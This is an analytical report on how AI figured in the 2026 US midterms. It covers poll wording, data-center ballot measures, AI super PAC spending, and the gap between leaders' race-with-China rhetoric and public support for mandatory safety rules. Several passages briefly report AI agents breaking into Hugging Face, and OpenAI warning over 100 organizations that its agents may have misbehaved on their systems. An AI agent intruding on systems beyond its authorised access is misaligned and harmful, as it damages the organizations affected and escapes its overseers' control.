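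An open-ended question doesn't suggest answers, so it picks up only what is already on people's minds. It probably undercounts AI somewhat, because a person who fears losing a job to a chatbot may answer "jobs", and one who blames a data center for a higher electricity bill may answer "prices". The political scientist Christopher Wlezien pointed out in 2005 that the question also mixes how important an issue is with how badly things are going. Someone can care a great deal about nuclear safety and never name it, because no reactor has failed lately.

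Other pollsters ask respondents to choose the most important issue from a list. The list reminds them of subjects they might have forgotten, but they can choose only one, so an issue that nearly everyone ranks fourth will score close to zero.

Candidate questions ask whether people would prefer, or be more likely to vote for, someone who takes a certain position. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reports that 71% of registered voters in September 2026 preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. Such questions overstate salience because they isolate one position, while candidates on a real ballot also have a party and a record on taxes, immigration and abortion. A loyal Democrat or Republican can truthfully say that she prefers candidates who support guardrails and still vote for the same candidate she would have chosen anyway.

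Voters' preference for candidates who support stricter AI guardrails may have little effect on how they vote. In the Quinnipiac poll, 71% of voters wanted such candidates and 39% wanted Republicans to win the House. Since these figures add up to 110%, at least 10% of voters wanted both, which is at least a quarter of those who wanted a Republican House. Some of them may have had a Republican candidate who favored guardrails, but others presumably cared more about something else.

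### Where AI ranked

The 1% figure came from the Republican firm Cygnal. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, called AI "literally the bottom option" at a webinar, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). A month earlier, an NBC News poll found that 3% of voters considered AI data centers the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). The exit-poll question was easier to say yes to because voters could call data centers a major factor along with any number of other issues. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) notes that data centers were not the most crucial issue.

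The Knight Foundation, which funds journalism and research on technology, found in a survey with NORC that 63% of Americans thought politicians paid too little attention to technology and AI (Knight Foundation (2026)). People can hold this view without intending to base their vote on it.

| Poll (2026) | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, November | What drove people's votes | 1% AI |
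| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% AI data centers |
| Exit polls, November | Whether data centers were a factor in the vote | More than half said crucial or major |
| Knight Foundation and NORC, September | How much attention politicians pay to technology and AI | 63% too little |
| Quinnipiac, September | Preference for candidates who support stricter AI guardrails | 71% |

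The results range from 1% on the most demanding question to 71% on the least demanding. For a legislator deciding how to vote on a bill, the top two rows are the better guide to how many people would put AI first. Those rows can miss people who would let AI decide their vote only between candidates they otherwise rate about equally.

By comparison, Gallup's *Most Important Problem* trend shows that between 25% and 38% of Americans named an economic problem each month from February to September 2026. CBS interpreted its exit polls as showing that economic issues hurt the president's party (CBS News (2026)).

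AI's salience does seem to have risen, though from almost nothing. Reason, a libertarian magazine that defends data centers, says they were "a practical non-issue as early as last year" and argues that nobody would have named them as a top issue in 2024. If so, 3% is a real increase. It is harder to tell how much concern about AI itself grew, because NBC's figure covers data centers and Cygnal's comes from a single survey. Balara's figures show that worry about AI was already growing before 2026, but growing worry does not necessarily change votes.

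### Data centers, jobs and AI safety

None of these figures isolates concern about the safety of powerful AI systems. Much of the campaign was about data centers, and people objected to them for reasons that safety tests would not address. Mills lists electricity bills, water use and environmental damage. Reason considers electricity prices the main concern, which would make anger at data centers partly anger about the cost of living. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether the centers would expand surveillance.

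Some voters also worried about jobs. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said that young union members in Michigan worried about what AI would do to the careers they were just starting. A law requiring developers to test whether their AI systems could help people make bioweapons would not address that worry. Mamo admitted that policymakers did not yet have robust answers for these workers.

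Data centers and AI safety are still connected as issues. Mamo thought voters were angry less about any specific thing than about a world "spinning faster and less and less in their control". Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, argued that broader anxiety about AI influenced how people saw data centers. If they are right, some opposition to local data centers is opposition to AI itself, and a candidate might be able to turn it into support for safety rules. The AI Policy Institute's June poll offers some evidence for this, since guardrails that included job protections made local data centers more acceptable.

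In November, voters decided 41 local measures on data centers, and the side opposing development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement. Persily saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that voted for restrictions.

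These were real votes, so they are stronger evidence than polls. But measures probably reach the ballot most often in places where people are already angry, so the 40 out of 41 result is weak evidence about the average town. Opponents also had an advantage because stopping construction leaves a neighborhood as it is. Mandatory safety tests would be a change, so they might do less well on a ballot.

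### What data centers did for the candidates

CBS found that most people who opposed a data center in their community voted for Democrats. A Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Climate Power, the campaign group that publicized the poll, had an interest in the finding. Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all long held by Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger about data centers with helping Democrats win control of Congress.

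It is hard to know how many votes the issue changed, because Democrats did well almost everywhere in 2026 and the president was unpopular on many subjects. CBS found that most Republicans opposed a data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, which left Democrats with little to distinguish them. Alternatively, Democrats in harder races may have been more willing to try a new issue, or the advertisements may not have worked. Comparing advertising with results can't show which explanation is right.

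### Which party voters trust on AI

Three polls from September 2026 produced different results on which party Americans trust more on AI. Quinnipiac found Democrats ahead by 42% to 29%, while a New York Times/Siena poll found a small Republican edge. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democratic Party more, 21% trusted the Republican Party more and 39% said neither could be trusted to do a good job, as Labow reports.

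AP-NORC's two-point difference is within the margin of error for such a lead, which is about 4 points. The 39% figure matters more. Quinnipiac didn't offer a similar answer, and only 13% of its respondents volunteered that there was no difference between the parties. Many people who distrust both parties will name one if asked which would do better.

This explains only part of the gap. Even among people who chose a party, Democrats had 59% in Quinnipiac's poll and 52% in AP-NORC's. Some of the remaining difference may be because Quinnipiac surveyed registered voters and AP-NORC surveyed all adults.

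Quinnipiac's respondents may also have answered the AI question based on their general party preference, since they favored Democrats by 13 points on AI and by 12 points for control of the House. On issues where the parties have long-standing reputations, the Democratic lead ranged from 3 points on immigration to 24 on health care. Sixteen percent of respondents had no opinion on AI, compared with at most 6% on any of the poll's six other issues. Neither party seems to have an established reputation on AI yet, so a party that took a clear position on safety rules could still gain an advantage.

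### The primary in New York's 12th District

The most expensive campaign fight over AI rules was the Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat in June 2026. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator and former computer engineer who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, a law on safety at the largest AI developers. Leading the Future, the industry-funded network that favors light national rules, spent more than $8.1 million against him. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards and has significant funding from the AI company Anthropic, spent about $15 million for him. Stan (2026) gives both totals in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Both networks work through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate.

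Leading the Future had promised to oppose policies that would help China gain superiority in AI. But at least some of its advertisements against Bores were about his earlier job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Bores has said he left over that work. Immigration enforcement was more likely than a law on AI safety to turn Democratic primary voters against him. The choice suggests that the group's strategists doubted the argument about competition with China would work on these voters, though they might choose differently in a Republican primary.

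Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. The industry network defeated a legislator it had singled out, although the safety network spent almost twice as much. Because the advertisements mentioned Palantir and the two candidates held similar views on AI, the result doesn't show whether voters favored or opposed safety rules.

The spending against Bores could still influence other politicians. He warned during the campaign that it would deter legislators from regulating the industry. A state legislator considering a similar bill might notice the $8.1 million more than Lasher's position on AI, but might also notice the $15 million spent defending Bores.

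### The general election

In South Carolina's Senate race, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing the Republican, Darline Graham. Stan calls this the industry's biggest bet on a competitive general-election race. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The nickname made data centers part of the campaign, but it had nothing to do with safety tests or China.

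AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost. Since candidates backed by the safety side lost too, the national swing to Democrats probably mattered more than anyone's position on AI. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. The two industries put $74.7 million into losing campaigns in those races and $28.3 million into winning ones. White's totals don't separate AI money from cryptocurrency money, so they can't show how well AI groups did alone.

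*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported in late October that AI super PACs were already changing tactics in the face of a bipartisan backlash. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Such spending persuades few voters, but it may earn the gratitude of the winners, who will soon vote on AI bills.

### How leaders can ignore a large majority

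Political scientists have long known that a majority in a poll may have little influence on policy. In a 1964 essay, *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Philip Converse compared the answers that the same Americans gave to policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many switched sides between interviews in ways that looked almost random. Converse concluded that most people have firm views on only a few subjects, and that each subject has an "issue public", a minority who follow it and care about it. Politicians have more reason to listen to that minority than to everyone else.

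Suppose that 800 of every 1,000 voters in a district favor mandatory safety tests and 200 oppose them. If 1% of the supporters would change their vote over the tests, a legislator who opposes them loses 8 votes. If 5% of the opponents would change theirs, a legislator who supports the tests loses 10. Supporting the tests would therefore lose a legislator more votes than opposing them, even before the opponents' donors spend anything.

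Nobody has measured these percentages for AI safety rules, and opponents may be no more committed than supporters. If so, low salience would leave legislators free to vote either way, and they would likely listen to party leaders, donors and lobbyists. A president who opposes a slowdown has more influence over his party's legislators when few of their voters are paying attention.

When Cygnal asked in a survey which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. They would welcome tougher rules, but few had made such rules a condition of their vote.

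### How the issue could become costly to ignore

Legislators also have to consider what voters might care about by the next election. In *The Logic of Congressional Action*, R. Douglas Arnold (1990) argued that legislators try to anticipate the anger of people who are not yet paying attention. According to Arnold, voters can punish a legislator for a policy when they notice its effects, can connect those effects to a government action, and can see what their own representative contributed. An opponent or an interest group can help them make the connection.

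Data centers meet these conditions well. People can see the building, they receive the electricity bill, and they know which officials approved the permit. Mamo observed that two governors, Republican Greg Abbott of Texas and Democrat Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. Mamo hadn't seen their private polling, but if the governors shifted because they expected trouble with voters, the issue changed their positions whether or not it decided either election. A survey of what drove people's votes would not capture that influence.

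The dangers of powerful AI systems are much harder for voters to see. When a safety bill fails, no immediate harm follows that voters can blame on the legislators who opposed it. A serious accident or attack would change that, particularly if the failed bill would have required tests for the same danger. Campaign groups could then easily use a legislator's recorded vote against testing in an advertisement, and a group like Public First would have the money to run it.

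Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, expects AI to drive future campaigns and thinks the country is "just seeing the beginning". The speed of the backlash against data centers supports this view. So does an October statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

AI came last in Cygnal's survey even though AI agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and company leaders had called for a slowdown in September. This frightening news did not make AI a leading voting issue, perhaps because the events did not directly harm most voters. Job losses might have more effect because people would feel them personally, but voters might then demand limits on layoffs instead of safety tests.

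A legislator who opposed safety rules in 2026 therefore ran little immediate risk with most voters. The risk over a six-year Senate term is larger and much harder to estimate, because it depends on accidents and layoffs that haven't happened. Supporting the rules also carried some risk, as Bores discovered, but more from industry spending than from any large group of voters who wanted AI companies left alone.

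## What leaders say about the race, set against what voters say

Few people based their votes on AI in 2026, which left national leaders free to follow their own views on competition with China. Most leaders agree with voters that American leadership in AI matters, but they disagree about whether safety rules would endanger it. President Trump prefers voluntary measures, unlike most of the public.

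### The race in leaders' own words

The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. In a line that RAND quotes, it wrote that America was racing for "global dominance" in AI. It also wrote that this dominance must be "unquestioned and unchallenged". In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector" could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

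Companies made similar claims to the government. OpenAI warned in March 2025 of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", as quoted by Abiri. Google said that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a "global AI competition".

Democrats have talked about a race too. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on May 8, 2025, called "Winning the AI Race", Republican chairman Ted Cruz, senior Democrat Maria Cantwell and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman all spoke of beating China. The title of President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI included the words "Advancing the United States' Leadership". But in Senate testimony for the AI company Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) complained that the Biden administration had not acted quickly or decisively enough to extend the American lead.

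A person can want to win the race and still support safety rules. Chhabra's main recommendation was to keep advanced chips and chipmaking tools out of China, which would require more government control of the industry. Swartz points out that Cruz, Trump and Trump's adviser David Sacks do make the race argument.

Trump again described AI as a race with China in September 2026, when company leaders called for slower development. He told reporters in Ireland that America was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". But both men left room for some safety measures. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that Trump acknowledged a need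 for some regulation, without giving specifics, and that Johnson wanted "some guardrails".

Trump's tone hardened the next day. In posts covered by ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also claimed that only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI and data centers.

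### Leaders who want to slow down

Trump was replying to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve AI capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed three steps: each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

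Altman and Elon Musk supported the call. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", a change of emphasis from OpenAI's warning about China 18 months earlier. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries also called for action to slow the pace.

Amodei still wants the United States to win, and rejects a halt in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic similarly argued in a paper on two scenarios for 2028 that democracies "must lead" in AI and should not squander their advantage in computing power.

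Sacks told the company leaders to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, and to stop pretending that they needed permission. That is hard to reconcile with the race argument, because if every leading American company slowed down voluntarily, China would gain as much ground as if a law had required it. Sacks may have assumed that other American companies would keep going at full speed, or his real objection may be to government compulsion.

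### The closest poll questions

The table sets some of these claims beside the poll questions that come nearest to them.

| Leader's claim | Closest poll question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Action Plan: America is in a race for global dominance | Pew, June 2026: how important it is for the US to be the world leader in AI | 43% extremely or very important; 34% somewhat |
| Trump: America is leading China | Pew, June 2026: which country is more advanced | 12% US; 36% China; 18% equal; 33% not sure |
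| Johnson: rushed regulation would lose the race | Change Research, March 2025: strict rules even if US companies become less competitive, or fewer rules | 62% strict rules; 20% fewer rules |
| Altman: competition doesn't justify recklessness | POLITICO, May 2026: safe AI even if China develops faster, or beat China with fewer safeguards | MAGA voters 42% to 42%; 54% of other Trump voters chose safety |
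| Jeffries: development should slow down | AP-NORC, September 2026: whether AI is developing too fast | 64% too fast |
| Trump: a strong president is the only guardrail AI needs | AP-NORC, September 2026: Trump's handling of AI | 31% approve; 67% disapprove |

Some poll questions only loosely match what leaders said. Pew asked about being "the world's leader", which a person can want without wanting dominance. Johnson predicted what regulation would do, but Change Research asked voters what they would choose if the prediction came true.

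Trump's claim about the American lead is the least widely shared, at least in Pew's wording. If Pew's result is more accurate than TechNet's 48%, Trump has to convince most voters that the United States is ahead before he can make them worry about falling behind.

### Whether leading matters

Swartz presents Change Research's polls as evidence that voters reject a common argument from policymakers. RAND, however, concluded from its spring 2025 survey that the public shares the administration's view of AI as a "must-win domain of strategic competition", calling the answer "a resounding yes". The last section of its report is titled "Public and Policy In Sync—At Least for Now".

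RAND's conclusion is reasonable if it means only that most Americans want their country to lead. No outside client commissioned the work, and Pew and Gallup found similar majorities. But RAND's 72% includes everyone who rated American leadership at 6 or more out of 10, and a 6 is much weaker than "must-win". The 37% who chose 10, which RAND labeled "critical to U.S. national interest", match the administration's language better. RAND ran the survey before the Action Plan came out, so respondents were not endorsing the plan or its approach to regulation.

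Most of the apparent conflict between RAND and Swartz arises because they answer different questions. RAND's ratings show that people value America's lead in AI, while Change Research's question shows what they would give up for it. RAND's respondents also gave more top scores to oversight of powerful AI than to American leadership.

Leaders and voters therefore agree that leading matters but differ over how much. If every national leader called leading extremely or very important, the gap with the public on Pew's question would be 57 points. Counting "somewhat important" as agreement too would reduce the gap to 23 points. Both figures probably understate the difference in priorities, since AP-NORC's respondents rated competition with China below the other goals they were asked about.

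### Whether rules threaten the lead

The size of this gap is unknown, because the tradeoff questions are worded on the assumption that safety rules have a drawback. TechNet found that 67% of voters were concerned about the effect of conflicting state laws on startups. Many people therefore accept that some rules burden companies, but that is a much weaker claim than that safety tests would put China ahead.

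Leaders disagree among themselves. Johnson predicts that hurried regulation would make the United States lose the race. Amodei thinks a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work and still let the United States keep its lead.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research organization Forethought, sets out the case for Amodei's view. Pacing means doing research on the most advanced AI at less than full speed while continuing to use existing AI. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because doubling computing power does not double the speed of research, this advantage might make the American lab's research only about 1.9 times as fast. By these figures, the lab could match its rival's speed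 with roughly 29% of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

The national figures give the United States even more room. If China has one unit of computing power and uses half of it for research, it has half a unit left for running AI in its economy and military. The United States, with nine units, could use the same amount for research and have 8.5 left, 17 times as much as China. Parrack adds that a steadier pace might not be slower, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

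The argument depends on keeping chips out of China and secrets inside American labs. Parrack concedes that a research lead is worth little if China can steal or copy American models. Parrack also considers what would happen if export controls failed, or if China pooled its computing power and American companies could not. The analysis assumes that pacing is good for safety and examines only its downsides.

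Abiri goes further, arguing that well-designed regulation often helps innovation by reducing uncertainty. The evidence for this is less direct, because much of the research on regulation and innovation is about environmental rules. An emissions standard may lead a carmaker to invent a better engine, but a safety test might only delay an AI system.

Some people who run or study AI companies also doubt that safety rules would make America lose its lead, so a voter who doubts it is not necessarily uninformed.

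### Which should give way

Abiri calls the most extreme position the "Regulation Sacrifice". It holds that each extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could achieve. Few voters seem to go that far. In polls that set safety against competition with other countries, between 20% and 43% of respondents chose competition. The highest figures come from Public First's 2024 poll and from MAGA voters in POLITICO's poll.

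Trump and Johnson haven't clearly taken that side either. They say that America can have guardrails and stay ahead, so they deny that the country has to choose between the two. Their position on who should enforce the guardrails is easier to compare with public opinion. Johnson said he would like technology companies to take the lead in making AI safer, and on September 29 Trump announced a voluntary agreement with six of them.

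The president and the public differ widely on whether AI safety checks should be mandatory. Voters in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll preferred required government review of new AI models to voluntary review by about three to one, and Republicans in ARI's poll preferred mandatory security tests to voluntary ones by about four to one. Both sponsors favor regulation, and neither question mentioned a possible disadvantage against China, so the true gaps may be smaller. But Annenberg, which takes no position on regulation, also found that a large majority thought the government had done too little.

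Leaders who want legislation are much closer to voters, at least in what they say. Superville and Tang note that neither Johnson nor Jeffries gave concrete steps for Congress to take, and that even narrow attempts to regulate the technology industry have failed over the years. Both parties agreed that guardrails were needed, but this had produced little for voters who wanted mandatory tests.

### An older survey of AI researchers

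Speeches are a poor guide to what leaders privately believe. It would be fairer to compare how voters and people with influence over AI answer the same question. Zhang and colleagues did this before ChatGPT existed. In September and October 2019, they surveyed 524 researchers with papers at two leading AI conferences, about 17% of those invited, and compared their answers with those of the American adults in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey.

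The public and the researchers rated how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage various problems carefully, on a scale from 0 to 3. The public gave "reducing risks from US-China competition over AI" an average of 2.52. The researchers gave it 1.77, lower than their rating for any of the other 12 problems. Researchers who had been undergraduates in China gave it 2.26, those from American universities 1.90 and those from European ones 1.59.

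This doesn't show that the public was keener to win a race, since people could have called the risks important whether they feared an arms race or feared losing one. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that some researchers may have thought the risks were real but doubted that companies and governments could help by managing them. The two groups differed in their attitudes to national security more generally. Researchers working in the United States gave the American military an average trust rating of 0.73 out of 3, compared with the public's 1.56.

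The result is now mainly of historical interest. The AI researchers of 2019 did not write laws, and many of them worked outside the United States. To measure the present gap, a pollster would need to ask members of Congress and their staff a question like POLITICO's and promise them anonymity.

### Whether voters' answers are too cheap to count

A leader who puts competition with China first can make a serious reply to these polls. Nobody has yet lost anything because of an AI safety law, so respondents can call the loss acceptable without giving anything up. Most voters know little about what losing the lead would involve. And if China did gain a decisive advantage, voters who had called the loss acceptable would still punish the politicians who let it happen.

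Polls probably overstate support for rules because the drawbacks are hypothetical. In the 2024 McLaughlin survey, two questions about China cut support for limits on AI from 66% to 50%, a net loss of about a quarter of supporters. A shift of that size would not reverse the larger leads. In Change Research's 2025 poll, strict rules would still lead by roughly 47% to 35% if a quarter of their supporters switched sides, and a tie would require about a third to switch. That question had already warned voters that American companies would become less competitive. Among MAGA voters and in Public First's poll, however, safety had no lead to begin with.

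Public support for beating China is also hypothetical. RAND notes that a third of American adults report using TikTok, despite repeated calls to shut down the Chinese-owned app on national security grounds. If leaders dismiss the 62% who chose strict rules because survey answers don't commit anyone to act, they can't treat RAND's 72% as a mandate for racing.

The dangers of moving too fast are also less hypothetical than they were. Parrack notes that by late October 2026, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations that its AI agents might have misbehaved on their systems. Voters can cite actual break-ins as a reason for safety rules, while losing the lead over China is still a forecast.

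Voters know little about the stakes, and many can't say which country is ahead. In RAND's survey, people more familiar with AI applications placed more value on American leadership, which gives the leaders some support. But using a chatbot teaches a person little about military power or the risk of losing control of an AI system, and people who value leadership may still want rules. The people who know the technology best don't all accept the race argument. Amodei and Altman want a slower pace, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia calls the risks overblown. In the 2019 survey, 68% of AI researchers wanted AI safety to have a higher priority.

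The prediction that voters would punish a real loss to China is the hardest part of the argument to rebut. People often care about a policy only after they feel its effects, and a Chinese military success that depended on better AI would be very visible. Still, many Americans already think China is ahead, and they do not seem angry enough to vote on it, since AI came last in Cygnal's survey of what drove votes in November.

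Voters might also punish a legislator who opposed safety tests shortly before a disaster that the tests could have prevented. If they would punish a legislator just as severely for supporting tests that lost the lead, supporting the tests would be the safer vote whenever the tests were more likely to prevent a disaster than to lose the lead. Polls don't measure those probabilities, so a legislator has to judge them from other evidence. A legislator might reasonably decide that the majority is wrong, but that wouldn't show that there is no majority.

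### Why some leaders differ from voters

Lobbying may be part of the explanation. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post to tell the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes it as part of a years-long campaign by technology executives. The investor Marc Andreessen had already argued in an essay against AI safety regulation that a Chinese victory was the greatest risk. Abiri similarly thinks that the race argument survives because it serves companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story.

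These accounts show that the industry promoted the argument and stood to gain from it, but not that the argument changed any leader's mind. Basu (2026) says in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump has favored fast AI development from the start, and lists attractions besides China: a construction boom, a rising stock market and technology executives competing for his attention. According to Basu, by September 2026 Trump saw the boom as his own and the calls for safety as an attempt to deny him his place in history. The executives may have been telling him something he wanted to hear.

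Industry leaders also no longer all push for the same policies. Huang, whose company sells chips to AI developers, spoke with Trump by phone during a live interview and agreed with him that there was too much alarm about AI. Amodei and Altman were asking for the opposite. Their critics say they have selfish motives too, and Sacks accused them of wanting to limit their legal liability for a damaging cyberattack.

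Leaders may also know things about China that voters don't, because they receive classified briefings. Outsiders can't check this. But classified information is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement over safety, since AI companies hold much of the relevant information. While arguing against the call for regulation, Sacks admitted to the companies' leaders, "I don't see what you see in the lab".

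Leaders may also be misjudging voters. In *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism*, Zapler (2026) observes that the worse Trump's poll numbers get, the more he insists that people agree with him. But Zapler also concludes that Trump follows his instincts rather than the polls, and that this has worked for him more often than not, so he may know what voters think about AI and not mind. Other politicians certainly noticed the opposition to data centers. Superville and Tang say both Republicans and Democrats were distancing themselves from the centers while the president continued to support them. Leaders had less reason to pay attention to opinion on safety rules, because so few people put AI first when they voted.

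### What changed after the autumn polls

The White House shifted its position somewhat in late September. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed what Trump called a "morally binding" agreement. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight and leaves open the possibility of future laws. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The polls probably didn't cause the shift, since AP-NORC finished its interviews only one day before the signing and Quinnipiac two days before. The hacking incidents and the companies' own warnings are more likely causes.

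Trump also accepted some cooperation with the rival he had warned about. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Amodei welcomed the steps in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which followed President Xi Jinping's state visit. The channel doesn't limit what either country can build, so it is much less than the mutual slowdown Amodei would like.

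Amodei went further in November, after the midterm elections, when he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside the companies. It would also slow the development of the most advanced models and limit how fast AI systems could be used to build their successors. Terry (2026) wrote on December 1 in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

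The election may matter more than the polls. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January (Parekh 2026, *AI*), and Huang was already briefing House committees behind closed doors in early December. Once in the majority, Jeffries will have to decide how to write the slowdown he called for in September into a bill, and Trump can veto whatever Congress passes.
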